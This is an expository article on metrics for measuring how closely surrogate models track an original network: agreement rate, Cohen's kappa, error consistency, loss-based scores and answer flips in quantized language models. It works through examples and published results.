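# Metrics for measuring how closely a surrogate model tracks the original network

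## What a surrogate is and what a fidelity score measures

A surrogate is a model that stands in for another model. In neural network research, the other model (the original network) usually has millions or billions of weights, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why the network produced a given answer. Researchers therefore build a simpler model that imitates the network, study the simpler model, and apply their conclusions to the original. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes the appeal of this approach: a user can reason directly with the simple model instead of querying the complicated one.

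A conclusion about the surrogate holds for the original network only where the two behave alike. Fidelity is how closely their behavior matches, whether or not either model is correct. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin warned in 2019 that an approximate surrogate adds a further layer of opacity and potential error. Both models can then be wrong, and they can also differ from each other. Fidelity scores are meant to measure that difference.

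### Four kinds of surrogate

A decision tree or a list of if-then rules is the most readable kind of surrogate. Craven and Shavlik published an early example, TREPAN, in 1995. The general method is to run the network on a set of inputs, record its outputs, and train the tree to predict those outputs instead of the true labels. This does not guarantee that the tree will match the network on inputs outside the set. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, fits a linear model to the network's behaviour only around one chosen input.

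Distillation trains a smaller "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Compression also produces a smaller copy, by deleting weights or storing them at lower precision. These copies are rarely easier to interpret than the original, and people make them mostly because they take fewer resources to run. As with other surrogates, the question is whether the copy still behaves like the original.

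The third kind replaces one part of a network. A language model is a stack of layers, and its activations are the numbers that pass through them as it processes a text. A sparse autoencoder represents the activations at one point as a few active features from a large dictionary, then reconstructs the activations from those features. A transcoder imitates a layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the block that transforms each token position separately, by predicting the block's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes the transcoder as a wider, sparsely active layer that approximates a densely active one, and reports training transcoders on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. To test either kind of surrogate, researchers splice it in, running the original network with the surrogate's output in place of the original part's output.

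A replacement model substitutes many layers' computations at once. In *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 report from Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey, Pearce and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, which reads the MLP input at each layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* distinguishes a full replacement model, which uses the transcoder's reconstructions everywhere, from a local one, which adds the reconstruction error back in to recover the original MLP outputs. A local replacement model matches the original's output by construction on the prompt it was built for, so a perfect score there is no evidence that the transcoder learned anything.

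All four kinds involve a trade-off between fidelity and simplicity. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses this as a single objective, minimising the sum of the surrogate's mismatch with the network on the inputs of interest and a penalty for size or complexity. A deeper tree or a larger set of active features usually matches the network more closely but is harder to read. This makes it tempting to score a complex surrogate but show people a simpler explanation. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) reports this problem in a family of methods that explain a network through human-readable concepts. Evaluations used a complex surrogate to compute high faithfulness, while users saw a simpler explanation that did not clearly lead to the model's output.

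### Logits, probabilities and loss

Most of the recent work concerns language models. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes that token a more likely continuation. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

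Suppose the text so far is "She took the train to" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. With invented logits, an original network and its surrogate might compare like this:

| Next token | Original: logit | Original: probability | Surrogate: logit | Surrogate: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 0.844 | 3 | 0.665 |
| Lyon | 2 | 0.114 | 2 | 0.245 |
| the | 1 | 0.042 | 1 | 0.090 |

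The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit in a column would leave its probabilities unchanged, so two models can have very different raw logits and behave identically.

Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts a real text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all positions in the text. If the sentence continues with "Paris", the original's loss at this position is 0.17 and the surrogate's is 0.41 (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms). If it continues with "Lyon", the original's loss is 2.17 and the surrogate's is 1.41. The surrogate is the same distance from the original in both cases, but it has the lower loss in the second. Loss becomes a fidelity score only when someone compares the two models' losses.

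That comparison requires giving both models the same text. If each model wrote its own continuation, one might choose "Paris" and the other "Lyon", and their later predictions would then be based on different text. Teacher forcing avoids this by feeding one fixed text to both models, so that each predicts every next token from the same prefix, regardless of what it would have written itself. Scores from teacher forcing take little compute, but they don't measure how far the two models would diverge when writing freely.

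### The choices inside a fidelity score

In the three-token example, both models rank "Paris" first, but their probabilities for it differ by 18 percentage points, so how closely they match depends on what we compare. Every fidelity score depends on four choices: what to compare (the label, the probabilities, the loss, the internal activations or a whole generated text), which inputs to test, how to measure a difference, and how to average the differences into one number.

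*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a general way to write this down. (The title refers to a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis of a brain scan found responses to social scenes in a dead fish.) The paper treats every explanation of a network as a surrogate that answers questions, or queries, about the network. A query can be "what is the output on this input?", and it can also be "what would the output be if this internal unit had the value 1?". The error of a surrogate *e* is then

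$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{surrogate's answer to } q)\right]$$

where μ is the distribution from which the queries come and *D* is the discrepancy measure. The remaining ingredient is the set of surrogates that the researcher is willing to consider, such as linear models or subgraphs of the network. No combination is correct for every purpose. The paper asks that researchers declare theirs, since the choice of μ alone can change which surrogate comes out best.

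In a toy case from the paper, a network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Consider three surrogates: one keeps only A, one keeps only B, and one keeps both, with any dropped unit fixed at 0. All three match the network's output on ordinary inputs. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 makes the network output 1, but the surrogate that keeps only B still outputs 0. Forcing B to 1 instead produces the same error in the surrogate that keeps only A. Only the surrogate with both units matches the network in both tests. When some surrogate matches the network on every query, as here, removing queries can never shrink the set of surrogates with a perfect score, so a perfect score on a narrower test is easier to reach and less informative.

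Even scores with the same name can measure the gap between surrogate and network differently. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures "local fidelity" as R², the share of the variance in the network's predictions that the surrogate accounts for, on artificial inputs generated around the one of interest. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) measures it as the root mean squared error (RMSE) between the two models' predicted probabilities on 50,000 synthetic samples. The two scores can disagree badly. If the network's probabilities near the input have a standard deviation of only 0.01, a surrogate with an RMSE of 0.01 has an R² of zero. The catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists accuracy, squared error, correlation and KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) under surrogate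 fidelity.

A fidelity score can also depend heavily on which inputs are pooled. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) examines how well open language models can stand in for closed ones. Its surrogates are existing models that were not built as imitations, but the scoring problem is the same. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the paper takes each model's log-odds (the difference between the logits of the two answers) and computes the squared correlation between models. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, this was 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 over those whose true answer was "true" and 0.35 over those whose true answer was "false". A good part of the pooled correlation came from the two models favoring the same answer, so it is a weaker measure of whether they were confident on the same questions. Squared correlation also ignores differences in scale.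 If one model's log-odds were always double the other's, the score would be 1 even though their probabilities differed.

Some scores add a fifth choice, the baseline that counts as zero. For R², a surrogate that always outputs the network's average prediction scores zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes an experiment in which the conclusion depends on the baseline. The experiment used probes, which are small classifiers that read a property off a network's activations and which the paper's framework treats as surrogates. Linear probes on BERT, an older language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than random guessing at every layer. The researchers then set a stricter baseline by training the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Against this baseline, no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the random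 copies, though the gap did widen in the later layers.

Laid out this way, some common scores differ as follows:

| Score | Output compared | Measure of difference | What a score of zero means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Top answer | Same or different | The models never agree |
| KL divergence | Full set of probabilities | Average log ratio | The probabilities are identical |
| Loss recovered | Cross-entropy loss | Difference in loss | The surrogate is no better than deleting the part it replaces |
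| Fraction of variance unexplained | Internal activations | Squared error | The reconstruction is perfect |
| R² against the network | Numerical prediction | Squared error | The surrogate is no better than a constant |

Zero is the best possible value in two of these rows and a bad one in the other three, so comparing figures across papers without checking the definitions can be misleading.

### Fidelity and accuracy

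None of these choices involves the right answer to the task, except where loss brings in a real text. It is easy to assume that a surrogate with high fidelity to a good network must itself be good at the task. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested that assumption on regression problems, where the output is a number. For each dataset the experiments needed a neural network and a linear surrogate that learned to mimic the network's outputs, and on two of the three Eshbaugh also reports a plain linear regression on the real data. The fidelity score, which Eshbaugh named the linearity score, is the R² of the surrogate *g* against the network *f*:

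$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x) - g(x))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

The first dataset was a sanity check. Eshbaugh generated noisy points from the curve *x* sin(*x*) between −4 and 4. The curve is symmetric around zero, so the best straight line through it is flat. The network fitted the data with an R² of 0.98, while the linear regression and the surrogate each had an R² of about −0.01. The linearity score was also about −0.01, which is correct for a network that no straight line can approximate.

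The second dataset contains medical insurance costs, and its linearity score was 0.92. Against the true costs, the network had an R² of 0.87 and the linear regression 0.78. Despite its high fidelity, the surrogate had an R² of only 0.67, lower than that of the regression, which has the same form but was fitted without using the network.

The direction of that result is unsurprising. Least-squares regression finds the best linear predictor of the data it is given, so another linear model can at most tie with it on that data, and a surrogate trained on the network's outputs also learns the network's mistakes. The size of the gap is harder to believe. If both linear models are least-squares fits, the surrogate's extra error equals the part of the network's error that is a linear function of the inputs. That extra error is 0.11 of the variance in costs (0.78 minus 0.67), and the network's total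 error is only 0.13. A simple linear correction would therefore remove about 85% of the network's error and raise its R² to roughly 0.98. The calculation is approximate on a finite test set, but a network with that much linear error would be strangely undertrained, so the 0.67 deserves some caution. Eshbaugh writes of "several cases" in which high-fidelity surrogates fall below linear baselines, of which the published tables contain this one.

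The third experiment is better evidence that fidelity and accuracy can come apart. Eshbaugh trained on California house prices using only the middle 80% of the income distribution, then tested separately on that range, on the lowest-income 10% of homes and on the highest-income 10%. A workshop poster by Eshbaugh (2026), also titled *Faithful to What?*, has the full results, with RMSE measured against true prices:

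| Test data | Linearity score | Network RMSE | Surrogate RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In the middle range and at the top, fidelity is nearly the same. Yet the surrogate predicts prices much worse than the network in the first case and better than it in the second. A reader who knew only the linearity scores could not have guessed which model to trust on which homes. (A score of 0.65 is not high fidelity by most standards, since it leaves a third of the variation in the network's output unexplained.)

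Eshbaugh reads the drop to 0.289 among the lowest incomes as a sign that the network is highly nonlinear there. That may be right, but the score could also be lower because predicted prices vary less among low-income homes. The score divides the mismatch between surrogate and network by the variance of the network's outputs, so the same absolute mismatch produces a lower score when that variance is smaller. Eshbaugh does not report the variance, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

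On the highest-income homes, the surrogate has lower error than the network, so it is the better model for predicting prices. But an auditor looking for the network's mistakes would want the surrogate to make the same ones, and its lower error is a sign that it does not reproduce some of them.

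## The agreement rate: how often the two models give the same answer

The simplest way to compare a surrogate with a network is to give both the same inputs and count how often their top answers match. For a network *f*, a surrogate *g* and *n* test inputs, the agreement rate is

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[g(x_i)=f(x_i)]$$

where the indicator **1**[·] equals 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. An input on which they differ is a changed decision, so an agreement rate of 95% means that 5% of decisions change. The true labels don't appear in the formula. Anyone who can run the network can therefore compute the rate on unlabelled data.

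### Fitting a tree to a network's answers

A global surrogate is supposed to match the network across the whole range of inputs. After fitting a tree or a list of rules to the network's recorded answers, the researcher measures the agreement rate on inputs not used for fitting. The rate on the fitting inputs would mean little, because a large enough tree can memorise every recorded answer.

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used the agreement rate to measure fidelity for TREPAN in the 1990s. An ordinary tree-learning algorithm has less data to work with as the tree grows, since each split divides the same examples among more branches. TREPAN therefore generates more inputs. It estimates how the values of each feature are distributed in the training data, draws random values that satisfy every condition on the path to the current branch,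 and has the network classify the result. It considers at least 1,000 examples, real and generated, before choosing a split. To split where agreement has the most room to improve, it picks the node with the highest value of (share of inputs that reach the node) × (1 − estimated agreement there). One weakness is that drawing each feature separately can produce combinations of values that never occur together in real data.

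Craven and Shavlik tested trees of at most 15 internal nodes on four tasks. For comparison they trained C4.5, a standard tree learner, on the true labels:

| Task | Agreement, TREPAN tree and network | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
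| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

TREPAN's trees, which learned from the network, were more accurate than trees that learned from the real labels on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate for insurance costs did worse than its baseline. TREPAN's trees plausibly did better than their baseline because TREPAN had an unlimited supply of examples labelled by the network.

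In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) also invented inputs but drew them from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, which can capture some of the dependence between features. Their trees matched the original model more closely than trees from CART, another standard algorithm, on all 12 pairings of a dataset and a model that they tested. Only one of the 12 scores is a plain agreement rate. In that test, the original model was a controller for a simulated car, and their tree chose the same action as the controller 81.3% of the time, compared with 78.6% for CART's tree.

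For classification tasks, their "fidelity" is an F1 score. With two classes, "flagged" and "not flagged", F1 is twice the number of inputs that both models flag, divided by the number the network flags plus the number the surrogate flags. Inputs that neither model flags don't affect it. The F1 gains over CART ranged from 0.003 to 0.082, and the largest was on a prostate cancer dataset with only 97 samples.

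### Tree and rule surrogates in 2026

Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared 12 methods of approximating a random forest (a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees) on 11 simulation settings and 67 real datasets. No method was best at everything. For classification, a rule-extraction method called inTrees had the strongest overall results on the real datasets. But in the classification simulations, the surrogate whose use of input variables most resembled the forest's was one of the forest's own trees, the one with the smallest average distance to the others. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that matching predictions is not enough to explain a forest, since a surrogate can reach the same answers through different variables. Similarly, Chlenski and colleagues found that when language models were used as surrogates for each other,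 matching predictions did not imply that the models relied on the same parts of the input.

Simple rules can also closely track much newer networks. A tabular foundation model reads a table of labelled rows and predicts labels for new rows without further training. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) proposed a short rule for each of several such models. For TabPFNv2, the rule is a vote among the labels, weighted by the layer 9 attention weights, which determine how much each new row draws on each labelled row. For TabICLv2, the rule averages the network's final representations of the rows in each class and picks the class whose average is nearest to the new row's representation.

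Biloš and colleagues required more than agreement to call a rule faithful. Its probabilities had to correlate with the model's at 0.85 or more, its accuracy had to be within three percentage points of the model's, and its top answers had to reach 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, a version of the agreement rate that subtracts chance matches. The rule also had to pass an intervention test that kept only the parts of the network it names. The rules met all these criteria on 40 of 49 datasets for TabPFNv2 and 43 of 49 for TabICLv2. On a third model, Mitra, the voting rule failed because its accuracy was 4.5 points below the model's. Biloš and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are conventions, but moving two of them slightly changed the counts by only a few datasets.

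In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model built surrogates of clinical risk models that it could only query. The surrogates' log-odds differed from the original models' by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's surrogates. A difference of 0.126 would move a predicted risk of 50% to about 53%. How many treatment decisions that changes depends on how many patients are near the cut-off for treatment, so the agreement rate between a risk model and its surrogate can vary with the cut-off.

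### When one answer is rare

Suppose a network screens card payments for fraud and flags 50 out of 1,000. A surrogate that never flags anything agrees with the network on the other 950, so its agreement rate is 95%, even though it agrees on none of the 50 flagged payments. *DeforestVis* (2023), which describes a tool for exploring surrogates made of one-split trees, warns that overall fidelity can be inadequate in this way on imbalanced data.

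Cohen's kappa exposes the problem. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960 for two people who sort the same material into categories. As *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022) recounts, Cohen considered raw agreement inadequate because some of it would happen by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

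$$\kappa = \frac{p_{obs}-p_{exp}}{1-p_{exp}}, \qquad p_{exp}=\sum_y P_f(y)\,P_g(y)$$

Here *p*<sub>obs</sub> is the agreement rate, and *P*<sub>f</sub>(*y*) and *P*<sub>g</sub>(*y*) are the shares of inputs to which the network and the surrogate give answer *y*. In the fraud example, the expected agreement is 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. The observed agreement is also 0.95, so kappa is 0.

An agreement rate of 95% can describe very different surrogates:

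| Surrogate's flags | Agreement | Agreement where the network flags | Agreement where it doesn't | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 50, of which 25 match the network's | 95% | 50% | 97.4% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 100, including all 50 of the network's | 95% | 100% | 94.7% | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa as a copying probability. If the surrogate copies the network's answer with some fixed probability, and otherwise draws an answer at random with the same class frequencies as the network, kappa equals that probability. The surrogate with 25 matching flags scores as if it had copied 47% of the network's answers and guessed the rest. This interpretation applies only when the surrogate gives each answer as often as the network does, so it doesn't apply to the surrogate with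 100 flags.

Kappa also depends on how common the rare answer is. The surrogate that flags every payment the network flags, plus 5.3% of the rest, has a kappa of about 0.64 when the network flags 50 payments in 1,000. If the network flagged only 5 in 1,000, the same error rates would give a kappa of about 0.15, even though the surrogate would be no worse at imitating the network on either flagged or unflagged payments.

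The per-class rates in the table avoid this. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), the review behind DFKI's catalogue, Moradi and Samwald (2021) computed fidelity separately for each class on imbalanced data, and defined the classes either by the true labels or by the network's predictions. It is also possible to group inputs by the surrogate's answer. The surrogate with 100 flags covers everything the network flagged, yet when it flags a payment the network agrees only half the time. A person who has only the surrogate in front of them needs this second figure. *ReasonX* (2026), a system for reasoning over decision trees, attaches a similar number to each leaf of a surrogate tree: the estimated probability that the original model would give the same prediction there. (The same logic applies to groups other than output classes, such as tasks or kinds of text.)

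### Why accurate models agree anyway

Two models can agree often just because both are usually right, even if neither imitates the other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) gives the example of two models with 90% accuracy whose mistakes are independent. Both are right on 81% of questions. If there are only two possible answers, they also agree on the 1% that both get wrong, so they agree on 82% in total. If each model is 99% accurate, they agree on 98%.

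Cohen's kappa on the answers doesn't remove this effect. If the two answers are equally common, the expected agreement is only 50%, and the two 90% models get a kappa of 0.64 with no connection between them except the task. In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos and colleagues dealt with this by applying kappa to whether each answer is correct. The result is called error consistency:

$$k=\frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp}=a_f a_g+(1-a_f)(1-a_g)$$

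where *a*<sub>f</sub> and *a*<sub>g</sub> are the two accuracies and *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. (The remaining share, 1 − *c*<sub>obs</sub>, is the rate of correctness flips.) Without the correction, overlap "mostly restates accuracy", as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) puts it in a comparison of vision models with people.

TREPAN's published figures contain enough information to try this. The four tasks appear to have two classes each. If so, the agreement rate and the two accuracies determine how many mistakes the network and the tree share:

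| Task | Agreement | Expected from accuracy alone | Error consistency | Share of the network's mistakes that the tree repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 71.9% | 0.79 | 90% |
| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 80.5% | 0.27 | 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 86.5% | 0.44 | 58% |
| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 84.4% | 0.74 | 83% |

The trees for heart disease and protein-coding DNA agree with their networks at similar rates, but the heart-disease tree repeats 90% of its network's mistakes and the protein-coding tree only 58%. Craven and Shavlik described all four trees as close approximations. That description is hard to accept for the promoter tree if the goal is to find out where the network goes wrong, because the tree repeats fewer than half of its network's mistakes.

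When both models agree because both are correct, the agreement is still real, and a company that runs a surrogate because it is cheaper can count all of it. The correction is for people who want to learn something about the network that they couldn't learn from the task alone.

As Klein and colleagues point out, error consistency can't be high when the two models' accuracies are far apart. If the network is 95% accurate and the surrogate 80%, the highest possible value is 0.35. If the network makes no mistakes on the test set and the surrogate makes some, the score is 0, however few the surrogate makes. Error consistency also counts two different wrong answers as a match, because the formula only uses whether each answer is correct.

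Goel and colleagues tried to fix that last problem, and to use the models' probabilities as well, with a score called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). It has the same form as kappa, for multiple-choice questions. The observed agreement on a question is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew an answer at random from its own probabilities, which is the sum of *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> over the options. The expected agreement comes from two imaginary models that always give the right option the same probability as the real models do on average, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. With *m* options per question and average probabilities *p̄*<sub>1</sub> and *p̄*<sub>2</sub> on the right one, this is

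$$c^p_{exp}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

CAPA is a poor fidelity score in this form. If a model assigns probability 0.7 to the right option and 0.1 to each of three wrong ones on every question, its observed agreement with an exact copy of itself is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. The expected agreement is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0. Goel and colleagues designed CAPA to detect shared mistakes between language models, and by their definition two uncertain models share few mistakes even if they are identical. Their variant for cases without probabilities, which counts the chosen option as 1 and the others as 0, makes more sense for a surrogate because an exact copy that makes some mistakes scores 1.

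Even a positive corrected score doesn't prove imitation. On two benchmarks, Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 language models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped beyond chance. The score expected from independent models is therefore too low a baseline for a surrogate of a capable model. A better baseline would be the score of an unrelated model with about the same accuracy.

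### How many test inputs are enough

An agreement rate is estimated from a sample, so its precision depends on the number of inputs tested. If a surrogate matches the network on 48 of 50 inputs, the agreement rate is 96%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 86.3% to 99.5%. If it matches on 4,800 of 5,000, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to about 95.4% to 96.5%. The smaller test is compatible with the surrogate disagreeing with the network on anywhere from 1 in 200 inputs to 1 in 7.

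Two models that agree on every test input may still disagree on others. If the true disagreement rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no disagreements in *n* independent inputs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. With no disagreements in 50 inputs, the true rate could still be up to about 6%. With none in 5,000, it could be up to 0.06%, or 600 disagreements per million inputs. TREPAN's stopping rule relies on similar reasoning. It turns a branch into a leaf once there is 95% confidence that the network gives the same answer for at least 95% of the inputs there. By the rule of three, this takes about 60 inputs that all get the same answer.

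Measuring agreement on a rare answer takes a large test set, because only the inputs where the network gives that answer count. In the fraud example, the network flags only 50 of the 1,000 test payments. For the surrogate that matched 25 of those 50, the interval is 36% to 64%. Similar inputs, such as many questions from one template, add less information than the same number of varied inputs, so the true uncertainty is larger than these formulas give.

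Kappa and error consistency have no equally simple interval. Klein and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which draws *n* inputs from the test set with replacement, recomputes the score, repeats this many times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In their simulations, with a true error consistency of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 inputs. It was wider for models that were nearly always right, and small samples of this kind also gave scores that were too low. When they reanalysed published comparisons between vision models and people, many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant. The bootstrap fails on a test set with no disagreements, because every resample also has none and the interval shrinks to a point, so the rule of three is a better guide there.

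No sample of this kind can prove that the two models agree on every input. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest or boosted tree ensemble has an exact surrogate, a single decision tree that gives identical predictions on every input. They also showed that even checking whether a given tree matches an ensemble everywhere is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in all cases.

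### Comparing how a forest and a tree group the data

Agreement rates don't show whether a surrogate treats the same inputs as alike. Aria, Gnasso and Iorio (2026), in *A Family of Divergence Measures for Evaluating the Reconstruction Quality*, propose a score for this, the normalized Loss of Interpretability (nLoI). It applies to E2Tree, a method that summarises a random forest as one tree. For each pair of data points, the forest has a value between 0 and 1 for how often its trees put the two in the same leaf, weighted by how well those leaves fit the data. The single tree has its own value, which is 0 whenever the two points are in different leaves. The score is the average, over all pairs, of

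$$\frac{(\text{forest value}-\text{tree value})^2}{\text{larger of the two values}}$$

so 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is the worst possible value.

Earlier validation of E2Tree used the Mantel test, which is based on the correlation between the two sets of values. The test measures association and ignores differences in scale, so the correlation would be perfect even if the tree's values were exactly half the forest's. nLoI measures agreement, so in that case each pair would contribute a quarter of its forest value.

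The score also splits into one part for pairs that the tree keeps together and another for pairs that it separates. A separated pair contributes exactly its forest value, which is the closeness that the tree fails to preserve. Aria and colleagues recommend averaging each part over its own pairs, since separated pairs usually far outnumber the others. An average above 0.3 for separated pairs suggests that the tree is splitting up points the forest treats as similar. An average above 0.1 within leaves suggests that the tree's values there are inaccurate. For example, if a leaf merges two classes, the tree may give every pair in it the value 1, while the forest gives 0.8 to pairs from the same class and 0.4 to mixed pairs. Their contributions are 0.04 and 0.36, so the larger error is in the mixed pairs.

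Aria and colleagues tested the score on three small datasets. As a baseline, they shuffled which data point was which in the tree's table of values and recomputed the score 999 times:

| Dataset | nLoI | Average after shuffling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower species) | 0.049 | 0.406 | 88% |
| mtcars (fuel consumption) | 0.144 | 0.338 | 57% |
| Boston Housing (house prices) | 0.176 | 0.211 | 17% |

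All three results have *p* < 0.001. Aria and colleagues take the similar scores on mtcars and Boston Housing to suggest similar quality per pair. The shuffled baselines make that doubtful, since the Boston tree is only 17% better than a random assignment of houses to its leaves. With more than 62,000 pairs, even a gap that small is highly statistically significant. The split into kept and separated pairs might explain the weak result, but Aria and colleagues report only the totals for these datasets.

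## Equal accuracy with different answers

Two models can have the same benchmark accuracy while getting different questions right. Researchers who compress or distil a model usually report its accuracy next to the original's, and they often treat a small gap as a sign that the two models are interchangeable. However, accuracy is calculated for each model separately, so it doesn't measure how often their answers agree.

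### How far apart two equally accurate models can be

Suppose a network and its surrogate are each right on 70% of questions. At one extreme, they give the same answer every time and agree on 100%. At the other extreme, the surrogate is right on every question the network gets wrong. Those questions make up only 30% of the test, so the other 40 points of the surrogate's accuracy must come from questions the network also gets right. The agreement rate *A* can therefore be anything from 40% to 100%. For accuracies *a*<sub>f</sub> and *a*<sub>g</sub>, the limits are

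$$\max(0,\ a_f+a_g-1)\ \le\ A\ \le\ 1-|a_f-a_g|$$

If the two accuracies add up to at least 100%, the gap between the highest and lowest possible agreement is twice the error rate of the more accurate model. The gap is 60 points for two models at 70% but only 10 points for two models at 95%. Equal accuracy therefore guarantees more agreement on an easy benchmark than on a hard one.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proves similar limits for correctness agreement, the share of questions that both models get right. If both models are 70% accurate, their correctness agreement lies between 40% and 70%. The score is easy to misread because even an exact copy of a 70%-accurate model scores only 70%. Dividing the score by the original's accuracy gives a clearer number, the share of the original's right answers that the surrogate also gets right.

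Here is a case with 1,000 questions and no change in accuracy:

| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 620 | 80 | 700 |
| Network wrong | 80 | 220 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Replacing the network with the surrogate turns 80 right answers into wrong ones and 80 wrong answers into right ones. These changes cancel, so accuracy stays the same despite 160 correctness flips, or 16% of the test. The surrogate keeps 89% of the network's right answers, and the error consistency is 0.62.

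Correctness flips leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. If the surrogate picks a different wrong option on 40 of the 220 questions in the bottom row, the number of changed decisions rises to 200 and the agreement rate falls to 80%, while the flip rate stays at 16%. The flip rate is therefore a lower limit on the rate of changed decisions. The two rates are equal when each question has only two possible answers.

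### Flips in compressed language models

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) coined the term "flips" in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, a study of compressed language models. They left out changes from one wrong answer to another for two reasons. On open-ended tasks, two models rarely write exactly the same wrong answer, so counting these changes would inflate the score. On multiple-choice tasks, users may not care which wrong answer they get. The second reason is weak for a surrogate that is supposed to reproduce the network's mistakes.

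Most of their tests used quantization, which stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, in fewer bits. They applied several quantization methods to Llama 2 and Yi chat models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. These are the results for the largest Llama 2 model on MMLU, a four-option exam covering many subjects, where the original scored 63.2%:

| Compression method | Change in accuracy (points) | Correctness flips | All changed answers |
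|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit weights only | −0.01 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.55 | 3.32% | 4.61% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | −0.24 | 3.73% | 5.04% |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights only | −0.76 | 4.05% | 5.91% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights only | −0.45 | 4.26% | 5.88% |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −0.78 | 5.65% | 8.08% |

Every method lowered accuracy by less than one point, yet the last one changed about 1 answer in 12. Ranking the methods by accuracy is also misleading, because SmoothQuant lost less than half as much accuracy as 8-bit bitsandbytes but flipped more answers.

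The 4-bit bitsandbytes version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model matched the original's accuracy on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, but 6.1% of its answers were flips. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, an 8-bit version of Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.5%, the same as the original, with 12.4% flips. Dutta and colleagues also removed layers from the end of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Flips on MMLU rose almost linearly as they removed more layers, even while accuracy had barely changed.

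The close balance between gains and losses is surprising. A right answer that changes always becomes wrong, but on a four-option question, a wrong answer that changes at random has only a one-in-three chance of becoming right. The original network also had more right answers than wrong ones on most of these tests, so there were more right answers to lose than wrong answers to correct.

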